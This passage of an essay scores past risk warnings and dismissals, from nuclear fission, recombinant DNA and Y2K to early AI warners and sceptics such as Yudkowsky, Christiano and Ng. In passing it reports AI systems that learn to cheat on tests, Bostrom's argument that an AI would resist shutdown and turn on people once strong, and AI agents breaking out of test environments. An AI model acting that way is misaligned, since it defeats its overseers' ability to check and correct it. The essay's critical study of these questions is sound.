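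Ord wrote that Szilard thought of the chain reaction the morning after Rutherford's speech dismissing atomic power, though a footnote adds that it may have been later. One objection is that the timing was no coincidence, because the speech prompted Szilard's idea. A reader replied that this makes technology look even harder to predict, since Rutherford could hardly have known that dismissing an idea would inspire it. Ord also suggested that Rutherford may have been deliberately playing down the prospect of atomic power. If so, the speech is a reason to distrust experts' public statements, but it isn't evidence about what they believe.

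Timing is a bigger problem for this example. Szilard's idea in September 1933 lacked its most important part. Physicists needed another five years to discover fission and another four to build a reactor. Rutherford was wrong to think that people would probably never get useful power from atoms, but he did not miss a breakthrough that was about to happen.

In 1939 Fermi called a chain reaction in uranium a "remote possibility". When colleagues asked what he meant by "remote", he said about 10%. The physicist Isidor Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if it means we may die of it. Three years later Fermi supervised the first such reaction.

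If Fermi meant 10%, his forecast wasn't necessarily bad, because events with a 10% chance sometimes happen. Nobody has collected enough of his other forecasts to tell whether he was well calibrated. The outcome still counts against him to some extent. If Szilard would have said 50%, the outcome favours Szilard's estimate by five to one. Fermi's wording was the more obvious failure, because most people take "remote possibility" to mean well below 10%. Fermi himself took the possibility seriously enough to join, reluctantly, in keeping some results secret.

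Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and the two of them flew in 1903. The only evidence for the remark is Wright's own account from 1908. He may have been expressing frustration after a bad season of tests, or he may have improved the story later. He also said it privately and, as far as anyone knows, only once, so it reveals little about the forecasts that experts publish. Ordinary hindsight bias probably doesn't explain the story. In Fischhoff's study of President Nixon's trips, people overestimated how confident they had been of what later happened, whereas Wright remembered doubting that flight would come soon.

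One reader of the critique complained that it is always possible to find some reason not to count an embarrassing prediction, and that these three are probably no more flawed than the average expert forecast. That is a reasonable reply to the objections about details, but not to the objection about selection. Suppose experts have publicly dismissed 1,000 technologies. If they were wrong 1% of the time, they made ten mistakes, and if they were wrong half the time, they made 500. A writer could find three good examples in either case. The AI researcher Stuart Russell has also used some of these examples, which may mean only that these writers read one another, or that equally good examples are hard to find.

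Defenders of the argument replied that small samples can be very informative. For example, a person with no idea what a jelly baby weighs learns a lot by weighing one. That is true if she picks it at random, but Rutherford was not a random choice. Their better answer was that if about a hundred technologies have been as important as aircraft and nuclear weapons, and those two surprised almost everyone, then at least 2% of such technologies came as a surprise.

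Even the atomic bomb did not surprise everyone. The first test was in July 1945, so Yudkowsky's claim implies that the bomb should have seemed decades away in 1940. The blog post *Don't Worry* discusses an article, published about two years before the Manhattan Project began, that told readers not to worry about chain reactions. But Ord (2022) notes that teams of scientists in many countries knew in advance that the technology might have tremendous implications. American advisers thought the bomb would be too difficult to build during the war, but British advisers disagreed.

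Forecasts also improved once the work was under way. In late 1942 Bush expected production to start around the end of 1944 or the beginning of 1945, at a cost of $400 million. The first bombs were ready in July 1945, about half a year later than he expected, and the programme cost $2 billion, five times his estimate. Wellerstein thinks the near-accuracy of the date was partly luck, because the project did not go as Bush had planned. The public was surprised mainly because governments kept the work secret.

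These cases show that a technology can be close even when a leading expert says it is far away. They don't show how often such experts are wrong, and they aren't evidence that a technology is close. An expert who calls something a remote possibility should be asked for a number, as Fermi was.

### How many alarms turn out to be false?

Yudkowsky and Ord collected cases in which experts were too dismissive, while critics of regulation have collected cases in which people were too alarmed. Hansen and Tickner checked 88 of the critics' cases for the European Environment Agency in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013).

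They found the cases by searching the literature and interviewing people from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had taken regulatory action against the suspected danger, such as a ban, a restriction or a warning label, and later evidence showed with "high confidence", defined as 67% to 95%, that the danger was not real. For that evidence, they used reviews by international bodies where possible, then national reviews, and individual studies only if there was nothing else.

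Only four of the 88 cases qualified.

| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The danger was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| People raised an alarm, but no government regulated | 11 | The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism |
| The critics looked at too few of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing one risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
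| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The four false alarms have little in common. In 1977, for example, the US government required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats, but scientists now think it does not affect humans the same way. American regulators stopped approving new uses of food irradiation for about two decades, although reviews later found irradiated food safe. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn because it expected southern corn leaf blight to ruin much of the harvest. The blight returned but caused much less damage than in 1970.

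The fourth case was the most expensive. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of swine flu, and one died. The strain resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, and no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population. The epidemic never came. After about 40 million people had received the vaccine, health officials suspended the programme because a rare neurological disease was at least five times as common among the vaccinated.

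Hansen and Tickner don't think Ford's decision was obviously wrong, given what scientists knew at the time. He could have been wrong about the flu and still have acted reasonably. But one of the government's advisers had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic, and the committee never properly discussed this. Two small studies had also suggested that the virus was mild.

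Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" and that fear of them should not prevent precautions. The Scientific Alliance, an advocacy group that thinks regulators have become too cautious, objected in a commentary for Cambridge Network that Hansen and Tickner's definition of a false alarm excludes most false alarms from the start. The group wrongly said that they consider the evidence on the MMR vaccine unsettled. Hansen and Tickner report that large studies found no link with autism, and they left the case out only because no government restricted the vaccine. But leaving it out for that reason shows that the group's main objection is correct, since many people would call the MMR scare a textbook false alarm.

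The proportion of false alarms depends heavily on which cases we include. Four of the 88 cases were false alarms, or about 5%. If we count only the 32 cases in which Hansen and Tickner decided whether the regulated danger was real, the proportion is 4 out of 32, or 13%. If we add the 11 alarms that did not lead to regulation, and assume that all of them were false, it rises to 15 out of 43, or 35%. Another 32 cases are unsettled and could move the figure a long way in either direction. Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might classify some cases differently.

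The more striking result is that 28 of the cases, nearly a third, were sound warnings about real dangers, even though people who wanted to show that society overreacts had put them forward as good examples. Claims that a past scare was baseless are therefore worth checking.

None of these percentages is a good base rate for warnings about advanced AI. Nearly all of the cases concern products, pollutants or diseases that already existed, so nobody had to predict whether they were possible or when they would arrive. Scientists could also run experiments on them, such as feeding saccharin to rats, which they can't do with a machine that nobody has built. The sample also leaves out warnings that were too speculative for any regulator to consider. Hansen and Tickner suggest that regulators often act only when the evidence is already strong. If so, there would be few mistaken regulations even if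 many warnings were wrong.

### Recombinant DNA

The 88 cases leave out a prominent candidate, the warnings about joining DNA from different species. Biologists learned to do this in the early 1970s, and some of them worried about what they might create. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes a 1971 summer school in Sicily where the biochemist Paul Berg spoke about combining DNA from a monkey tumour virus with DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. About eighty people stayed up until midnight arguing about the hazards.

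In July 1974 Berg and several colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to pause two kinds of experiment. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, one kind gave bacteria resistance genes that their species did not already have, and the other inserted genes from animal viruses into plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria can carry. The letter, quoted in *Trust in Science*, warned of infectious DNA "whose biological properties cannot be completely predicted in advance". Scientists also worried that biochemists, who were doing much of the work, had less experience than microbiologists in handling dangerous organisms, according to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*.

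The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar, California, on 24–27 February 1975 (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). The participants agreed that researchers should plan containment into every experiment and match it as closely as possible to the estimated risk. They knew their first estimates would be largely intuitive. *Exploring the Impact of Tensions in Stakeholder Norms* explains that the participants expected scientists to revise containment levels as they learned more.

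The US National Institutes of Health issued strict rules for recombinant DNA research in 1976 and began to relax them in 1978. By the early 1980s, most routine experiments faced few special restrictions. The techniques became standard in laboratories around the world, and no epidemic followed.

While the strict rules were in force, the lack of accidents could have meant either that the experiments were safe or that the precautions worked. Relaxing the rules helped to tell which, because scientists then did far more experiments with far less protection. After n experiments without an accident, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence that the chance of an accident is below about 3/n per experiment. A million uneventful experiments would put it below about three in a million. This is good evidence that routine gene splicing is safe, but little evidence about the safety of rare experiments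 of a different kind, such as deliberately making a virus more contagious.

Much of the original warning was therefore a false alarm, but acting on it was still reasonable. The pause lasted seven months and affected only some experiments, although the containment rules slowed research for several years. Some scientists thought even this was too much, and James Watson, who had signed Berg's letter, later regretted doing so. Unlike most early warnings, this one came from leading experts in the field, who could stop the work by agreeing among themselves to stop.

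### The year 2000 problem

People disagree about whether the year 2000 problem was ever very dangerous. To save memory, early programmers had stored years as two digits, so many programs would read "00" as 1900. A bank's computer might calculate that a loan running from 1998 to 2003 lasted minus 95 years. Programmers had been pointing this out for decades, and by the late 1990s some people were predicting failures of power, banking and transport. Governments and companies spent around $300 billion on the problem, by common estimates. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

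The warning about the Y2K bug passes most of the tests for having averted the disaster it predicted. The people who gave it named a date and explained exactly what needed fixing, and organisations carried out the repairs. Programmers found many real faults, and some of those they missed did cause harm. In Sheffield, for example, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave about 150 of them incorrect estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

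Italy and South Korea prepared much less for the Y2K bug than the United States or Britain did, but their problems were no more serious. If repairs had prevented a catastrophe in the countries that made them, we would expect at least a small one in the countries that did little.

There are other explanations for this. Some of the less prepared countries relied less on computers. They also used American software, which its makers had already corrected, and those that started late could copy others' methods. But many American schools and small businesses also did very little to prepare and had few problems. Most of them used standard software, so their experience is not a good guide to what would have happened to a large bank with forty-year-old programs of its own.

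The evidence suggests that the warnings were partly right. The fault was real, and it made sense to repair the most important systems in advance. But the predictions of general collapse were probably wrong, and many organisations could have waited and fixed whatever broke.

### Self-replicating nanotechnology

The engineer Eric Drexler warned about a technology that has never arrived. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), he described molecule-sized machines that could build almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves. A machine that copied itself every thousand seconds would have more than 68 billion descendants after ten hours. Drexler thought this could bring enormous wealth, but he warned that tough replicators escaping into the wild might outcompete living things and consume the biosphere. People called this the "grey goo" scenario.

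In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* brought the warning to a wide audience and argued for giving up some lines of research. Yudkowsky was among those who expected the technology soon. The chemist Richard Smalley, who had won a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued that Drexler's machines could not work, partly because atoms would stick to any tool small enough to move them. In 2004 Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering found no evidence that anyone would build self-replicating machines in the foreseeable future. They advised regulators to attend to the possible toxicity of tiny manufactured particles, which companies were already selling.

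Drexler himself wrote in 2004 that molecular manufacturing would not need free-roaming replicators, since fixed machines in a factory would be easier to design and more efficient. A grey goo accident would then be very unlikely, though someone could still build replicators on purpose.

Forty years after *Engines of Creation*, nobody has built the machines it describes. Anyone who expected them by 2010 or 2020 was clearly wrong. Their absence is weaker evidence that they are impossible, because bacteria are already self-replicating machines made of molecules. But bacteria also give reason to doubt the book's most dramatic claim, that such machines could consume everything, because limits on energy and nutrients have stopped bacteria from doing so for more than three billion years. The prediction about harm remains untested because it depends on the machines being built.

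Drexler's warning is the past case that should worry people who warn about AI most. Like them, he combined simple arithmetic about rapid growth with a technology that nobody had built, and intelligent people found the argument persuasive. Unlike Drexler's technology, AI has since gone from a distant possibility to systems that do real work, so the two warnings no longer face the same doubt about feasibility. But in both cases, a persuasive chain of reasoning can go far beyond what any experiment has tested.

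### Recurring panics

Some critics see alarm about AI as the latest in a long line of unjustified fears. In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, says the earlier fears all proved wrong. His examples include a magazine's 1964 announcement that the world had entered an age of famine, and fears in the early 1970s that the earth, which now supports eight billion people, could not support four billion.

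Another of Lewis's examples shows how easily a list of false alarms can include a warning that doesn't belong on it. In 2019, a year before the Covid-19 pandemic, someone warned that the next pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions. Lewis counts this as a failure because Covid-19 killed 7 million people in three years, but that figure covers only the deaths that countries reported. The World Health Organization estimated about 15 million more deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021 alone.

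Lewis's class also excludes successful warnings, such as those about asbestos and the ozone layer, because he defines it as a list of catastrophes that never occurred. He makes an exception for nuclear war, which he considers the one technological danger that could have destroyed civilisation. With that exception, the record is no longer a series of failures, and Szilard's warning counts as a success.

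In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), the psychologist Amy Orben describes a recurring cycle of alarm about new technologies. In 1941 an American paediatrician reported that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas. Similar fears followed about television, video games and social media. In Orben's account, a new technology becomes popular with the young, parents and politicians become alarmed, and politicians ask scientists for answers. The scientists start almost from scratch, with little theory to guide them and no good way to build on earlier research. Attention shifts to another new technology before they can reach firm conclusions.

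Orben mainly criticises how slowly researchers produce useful evidence, though she is often misread as claiming that such fears are always baseless. She argues that society usually moves on before anyone has established whether a technology is harmful, so the original worry about radio could have been right even though people no longer share it. But widespread alarm is a poor sign of danger, because it appears with almost every new medium.

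Orben's cases are a suitable reference class for worries about children and chatbots, which also concern the gradual effects of a product that people already use. They are much less relevant to the warning that AI could escape human control. A few people first gave that warning decades before AI was popular, whereas the panics she describes began after millions of families had bought a radio or a television.

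The table shows what the warnings got right and wrong in the main cases. It leaves out the route because only Szilard's warning depended on an unknown route.

| Warning | Was it feasible? | Was the date right? | Did the harm occur? | Did acting early help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szilard on nuclear weapons, 1933–1945 | Yes, but through fission, which he had not foreseen | He gave no firm date, but was right that bombs could matter in the war | The bomb and the arms race came, but Germany never built one | Secrecy probably slowed Germany slightly; the letter to Roosevelt changed little |
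| Berg and colleagues on recombinant DNA, 1974 | The technique already existed | Not in question | No epidemic, even after the rules were relaxed | It gave scientists time to learn, at a moderate cost |
| US government on saccharin, 1977 | The product already existed | Not in question | Not in humans, according to most scientists | Not for health, though it encouraged research on sweeteners |
| Programmers on the year 2000 problem | The fault already existed | Yes, the calendar fixed it | Some local failures, but no general collapse | Yes for the most important systems; doubtful for many others |
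| Drexler on self-replicating machines, 1986 | Still unproven | Early dates proposed by others have failed | Untested, because nobody has built the machines | Unknown |

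## The early AI warners and their critics, claim by claim

Nobody can test Drexler's warning much further until someone builds a replicator, but AI has advanced enough for us to check several parts of the early warnings about it. Both the warners and their critics were right about some parts and badly wrong about others.

### Turing, Wiener and Good

Alan Turing warned about thinking machines before the field had a name. In a 1951 lecture, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, he said that they would soon outstrip people and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. He told BBC listeners the same year that this danger, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next thousand years. That forecast can't be proved wrong until 2951, so he deserves almost no credit for its date.

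Turing had been more precise in 1950, when he predicted that by about 2000 a computer would fool an average questioner at least 30% of the time in a five-minute conversation. No program came close in 2000. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges who talked to both GPT-4.5 and a real person for five minutes took GPT-4.5 for the person 73% of the time, so Turing's date was about 25 years too early. But in 1952 he said that a test with no questions barred was at least a hundred years away, which now looks too long. He was more consistent about the method, which was to build a program like a child's mind and teach it, partly with rewards and punishments.

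The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave no date in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), but he described the harm more exactly than anyone before him. Arthur Samuel of IBM had written a draughts program that learned to beat its author. Wiener warned that a learning machine can act faster than people can follow, so they may not see that it is doing the wrong thing until it is too late to stop it. He said people had better be sure that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really want, and not a "colorful imitation" of it.

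Samuel replied in the same journal that a machine has no will of its own and that, apart from occasional malfunctions, only what people put into it comes out. Wiener was closer to the truth. Developers who reward a system for passing tests now often find that it has learned to cheat on them. Samuel could have answered that the developers chose the reward, but that doesn't address Wiener's worry that people would ask for something other than what they wanted.

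Good changed his predicted dates for advanced AI over the years. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, so it would arrive between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he guessed 1978. By 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years, as Muehlhauser (2016) found in a study of past AI forecasts. That was 16 years later than the date he had given eight years earlier. The last year in his 1970 range, 2004, passed more than two decades ago.

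Good, the most cited early warner, also changed his mind about whether to build the machine quickly. James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013) quotes a 1998 biographical note in which Good recalled his old opening sentence, that human survival depends on building the machine early. By then he suspected that "survival" should be "extinction", and thought that competition between countries would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

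### What the first AI researchers predicted

Good's mistaken dates come from a period that people often cite as a reason to ignore any forecast about AI, because the field's founders supposedly promised human-level machines within a few years. Muehlhauser checked the original sources and concluded that some of the founders were wildly optimistic between 1956 and about 1973, but that later writers have exaggerated their optimism.

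Herbert Simon, one of those founders, did say in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. He is better known for writing in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser notes that in the same passage Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face, so he may not have had human-level intelligence in mind. That softens the prediction less than it seems to, because people can keep a comparative advantage in a job that machines are able to do if the machines are worth more elsewhere. Simon still said that machines would be technically able to do all human work by about 1980, and they weren't.

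The most quotable prediction is probably not genuine. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky of MIT as saying a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being would exist "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied it at once and wrote a long rebuttal. The article also claimed that a Stanford robot called Shakey could explore the moon for months without instructions, though it could hardly get down a straight corridor. It misspelled the robot's name and gave Turing's first name as "Ronald". The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website that collects failed forecasts, still lists the quotation as one of Minsky's errors.

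His authentic predictions were less extreme. In 1961, when he was 33, he said that machines "may" surpass us in general intelligence within our lifetime. In 1967, he said that people would substantially solve the problem of artificial intelligence within a generation. He died in 2016, so the first prediction was wrong if he meant his own lifetime, though saying "may" committed him to very little. The second was wrong by any ordinary meaning of "generation".

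A 1972 survey gives a better idea of what the whole field thought. In it, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI said when they expected computers to show intelligence at the level of an adult human.

| Answer in 1972 | Share | How it looks in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Within 20 years | 27% | Wrong by 1992 |
| In 20 to 50 years | 32% | Wrong by 2022, though perhaps not by much |
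| In more than 50 years | 42% | Still possible |

Even near the height of the optimism, the largest group of respondents thought human-level AI was more than half a century away. Today's systems are better than most adults at mathematics and programming but worse at some other work. If they already count as human-level AI, "about fifty years" was an excellent guess. Nobody asked the respondents how confident they were, so there are no probabilities to score.

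Donald Michie, who reported the survey in 1973, also gave the answers to a question about the risk of machines eventually taking over human affairs. About half of those who answered called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial. Takeover was evidently a familiar worry among AI researchers half a century ago, even if few of them worked on it.

After the early 1970s, experts seldom predicted human-level AI. Muehlhauser knows of only three published forecasts between 1971 and 1992. The boom of the early 1980s was mainly about "expert systems", programs that copied a specialist's rules for some narrow task. AI researchers themselves coined the term "AI winter" at a 1984 meeting, where they warned each other against raising hopes too high. People who say that AI has repeatedly disappointed are right about commercial promises. But there was really only one bad episode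 of promising human-level intelligence, and one case can't support much of a base rate.

Some people at the time saw that the optimists were wrong. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, said in 1961 that recognising patterns and translating languages might require a new type of computer in which no single component had a simple function of its own. This is a fair description of a neural network. Two years later he called the simulation of nerve cells important in the long run but expected nothing spectacular from it for a decade or two. He also said of machines threatening to take over that "this bridge is a long way in the future". Shannon predicted both the route to AI and its timing better than Good or Minsky, and he never claimed that the danger was imaginary.

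Muehlhauser asked himself whom he would have believed. He guesses that after fewer than 15 hours of talking mostly to Simon and Minsky, he might well have shared their optimism. After more than 40 hours of study, he thinks he would probably have sided with Shannon, especially if he had read Dreyfus. He admits he can't be sure, because he knows what happened next and can't read Dreyfus's 1965 report as someone without that knowledge would.

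### Bostrom and Yudkowsky

Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky did more than anyone else to turn these scattered remarks into a developed argument. Bostrom's dates have held up so far, partly because he was careful with them. In 1998 he made a case for expecting superhuman AI in the first third of the twenty-first century, a period that ends in 2033. In *Superintelligence* (2014) he reported surveys in which researchers gave human-level AI an even chance by about 2040, and he thought the researchers had put too little probability on later dates. He covered so many routes to superintelligence, from machine learning to scanning human brains, that he deserves little credit for including the right one.

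Bostrom contributed mainly to claim four, the harm. He argued that a system with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, since both would help it reach the goal. A clever enough system might also behave well while it was weak and turn against people once it was strong. Yudkowsky had developed many of the same ideas earlier, and he made much bolder predictions based on them.

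Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at GovAI, collected some of those predictions after Yudkowsky published a post on 1 April 2022 announcing that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". The post was nominally an April Fool's joke (Kraus 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Garfinkel took it to mean that Yudkowsky thought AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. He worried that newcomers were accepting this view because it was Yudkowsky's, and he argued that they should give Yudkowsky's estimate no more weight than that of any other intelligent person who had studied the subject for a long time.

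Two of Yudkowsky's early predictions clearly failed. In 1999, when he was about 20, he guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010" and would by default lead to human extinction. This prediction was a large part of the reason for founding the institute that became MIRI, which at first planned to build a superintelligence before anyone could misuse nanotechnology. In 2001, he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". The institute started designing a programming language, Flare, for this purpose.

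Garfinkel's third example, Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, is the most useful because it was about how advanced AI would be developed. In Yudkowsky's typical scenario, "a brain in a box in a basement", a small team would find some deep insights and write a program clever enough to improve its own code, which would lead to an intelligence explosion. Until then, AI would have had little effect on the world, and the team would need little computing power. Hanson expected progress to come from many contributors, and thought Yudkowsky underrated both computing power and "content", the knowledge a system has to acquire.

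Yudkowsky gave several reasons for his view:

- The human genome fits into less than a gigabyte, so the design of a mind can't be very long.
- The brain does not look very complicated next to a large computer operating system.
- Chimpanzees have brains much like ours and yet do no science, so a small change in design can have an enormous effect.
- Natural selection is a simple process, and it produced the human mind.

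Garfinkel finds these arguments far too weak to support such an extreme forecast. A short program can still need a vast amount of computing power to learn anything, and a lack of that power would then hold people back more than a lack of insights. This is roughly what happened. The programs that define today's leading systems are fairly short, but companies spend billions of dollars on the chips and data to train them.

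Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky was predicting that output would grow by twenty orders of magnitude in a week. Yudkowsky answered that this didn't sound right, except perhaps at the very end, after the AI had nanotechnology. He imagined some years of work to reach a critical point, then growth by a factor of a hundred to a million before nanotechnology arrived. Garfinkel presents the twenty orders of magnitude as something Yudkowsky thought plausible. He quotes Yudkowsky's reply in a footnote and says that the prediction is extreme either way, which is fair.

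Hanson was right about computing power and data, but he didn't foresee modern AI either. He praised Cyc, a project whose staff typed in common-sense facts by hand, which now looks like a dead end. Yudkowsky says events have fit his views better than Hanson's, because people who expected gradual progress did not expect anything like AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. *The Problem* (Bensinger et al., 2025), MIRI's introduction to the danger, notes that within about a year Go programs went from never having won a match against a professional to never losing one. That looks like a leap, but it happened in a single game, and it took one of the best-funded laboratories in the world and a great deal of computing power.

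On the evidence so far, the basement scenario was wrong about who would build advanced AI and what they would need. We don't yet know whether there will be a sudden leap once AI systems do most of the research.

### Whether to trust a pioneer's probabilities

Garfinkel called his examples cherry-picked, said that a full review would surely look better for Yudkowsky, and put the chance that he would later want to correct something at about 50%. In a follow-up, he explained that he had read through old papers and mailing lists, formed a bad impression of Yudkowsky's record, and then written down the first examples that came to mind. He now thought that his central claim, about how far people should trust Yudkowsky, was "importantly under-supported", and he was ready to drop one of his later examples.

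We cannot work out Yudkowsky's hit rate from a list like this, just as we cannot work out how often experts are wrong from a list of Rutherford's and Wright's mistakes. But the list does show that he twice made a confident, dramatic forecast about a technology and organised his work around it, and that both forecasts failed. Garfinkel still thinks this shows a bias towards overconfidence, and it is hard to disagree. One defender compared the nanotechnology prediction to a silly school essay. Garfinkel answered that few twenty-year-olds conclude that a technology will probably kill everyone within about a decade and then found an organisation to prevent it.

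Another defender conceded that Yudkowsky had been obviously wrong about when nanotechnology would arrive, but said he was right that it would be very dangerous if everyone had it. This distinction is valid under the five claims, but it leaves no successes to support his belief about the danger.

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, gave the best reply. He wrote that thinking in a new field is very different from forecasting next year's news, and that "a mixed track record is the price of entry". Most people with cleaner records got them by never making a big claim. Ngo agrees that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident. But he thinks deference, or adopting a view because someone else holds it, is mainly useful for deciding which ideas deserve attention, and that Yudkowsky has been better at identifying those ideas than almost anyone. Many researchers who once ignored Yudkowsky's concerns now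 share some of them.

Garfinkel disputes that originality makes someone's probabilities reliable, though he does not question Yudkowsky's originality. The first person to take a theory seriously may be attached to it, and may have been first only because, like a reckless analyst who keeps predicting market crashes, he was confident before the evidence justified it.

Ngo tried to show with numbers that the exact probability seldom matters. Suppose a research plan is worthwhile only if certain claims of Yudkowsky's are true, and that he gives them 90% while everyone else gives them 10%. A cautious funder might halve his figure to 45% and give it 30% of the weight. Her probability is then

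0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.1 ≈ 0.2

This is twice the figure she would get by ignoring him, and Ngo considers a factor of two small next to everything else that is uncertain about funding research. Rohin Shah, who also works on AI safety, objected that for some choices the factor is enormous. If AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone, preventing an extinction-level pandemic makes a lasting difference in only one case in 10,000. If the figure is 50%, it does so in half of them. (Shah had heard the 99.99% second-hand, and Yudkowsky may never have said it.)

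Each is right about a different decision. People choosing what to read or study should care most about who has had good ideas. But dividing a budget between AI and pandemics requires a probability, and nothing in Yudkowsky's record suggests that his is better than other people's. We can't tell from either point whether he is right this time, because a person can be "a serial doom-monger, and still be right" (Shariatmadari, 2025, *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*).

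### The mathematics olympiad forecasts

Yudkowsky has made one forecast with a probability, a deadline and an opponent. In November 2021, he and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects AI to transform the world more gradually, looked for a future event on which their forecasts differed. They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. Christiano (2022) recorded the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He put the probability that an AI would be able to win a gold medal by 2025 at 8%. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%", and since he never raised the figure, Christiano treated it as 16%.

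In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records that the DeepMind system scored 35 points out of 42. Christiano accepted that he had lost.

Yudkowsky gave an AI winning gold a 16% chance and Christiano gave it 8%, so the result favours Yudkowsky by a likelihood ratio of 2. A reader who had trusted the two equally and counted only this result would now favour Yudkowsky by two to one. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1 in Christiano's favour. Neither forecast was good, with Brier scores of 0.71 for Yudkowsky and 0.85 for Christiano, both worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have scored. One commenter on the bet believed that most people who worked in deep learning would have given a probability above 16%.

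Christiano had said beforehand that if he lost, he would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. He also warned that the question mostly tested one hunch about a field he had never worked in. Both men had spent at most a few hours on it. The result is therefore evidence that AI was advancing faster than Christiano expected, but fairly weak evidence about whose theory of intelligence is better.

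Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding anything else to bet on. Yudkowsky expects life to go on more or less as usual until AI suddenly ends it, while Christiano expects growth to become visibly faster and faster first. Both therefore extrapolate the same trends for the next few years. Yudkowsky named some events he considered likelier on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years before any catastrophe, but none has happened yet. When two theories make the same predictions until shortly before the end, nobody can use their track records to choose between them in time to be useful.

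Yudkowsky also claims credit for recognising the importance of advanced AI long before most people who now worry about it. Critics have objected that such claims don't count as a track record because he attached no probabilities to them. That is a reasonable standard, but critics who apply it must also exclude most of Garfinkel's examples of Yudkowsky's misses, which had no probabilities either.

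### Scoring the dismissals

People who said there was nothing to worry about were also making forecasts. In March 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, said that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. He granted that killer robots might exist in the far future, but argued that the problem was too remote for anyone to do useful work on it.

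It is too early to judge his implied date, because nobody has built a machine that surpasses people at everything. But he was wrong that there was nothing useful to do. Two years later, Christiano and several colleagues published a way to train AI systems on people's preferences between behaviours, and companies later used similar methods to make chatbots follow instructions. AI agents have also broken out of their developers' test environments in the eleven years since Ng's remark, although nobody has set foot on Mars in that time.

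Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, relied on a survey in his 2016 *MIT Technology Review* article, *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*. Eighty fellows of the main American AI society told him when they expected superintelligence, which Bostrom defines as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. None chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose ten to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never.

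The first ten years ended in September 2026 without a superintelligence, so the fellows were right not to choose that option. Their other answers can't be judged until 2041 or later. Etzioni had asked the fellows when superintelligence would arrive, but in the article's headline he drew a conclusion about whether it would be harmful. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed this out in the same magazine two months later, adding that a person can expect superintelligence in thirty years and still be very worried about it.

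Ng's and Etzioni's statements are famous partly because they now look bad, so they are no more a fair sample of sceptics' claims than Garfinkel's examples are of Yudkowsky's. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, Dan Luu tries to do better by going through the predictions of one widely cited sceptic, the writer Ed Zitron. In a November 2024 talk that Luu examines, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that Google and Microsoft no longer knew how to grow. Meta's revenue rose by 22% in 2025 and by 30% in the first half of 2026, and the other two companies also grew strongly. Luu thinks Zitron's reasoning was as bad as his predictions, since he relied on outside estimates that Facebook's traffic was falling when Meta's own accounts showed no such decline. But these are forecasts about business, and AI could still be perfectly safe even if every one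 of them were wrong.

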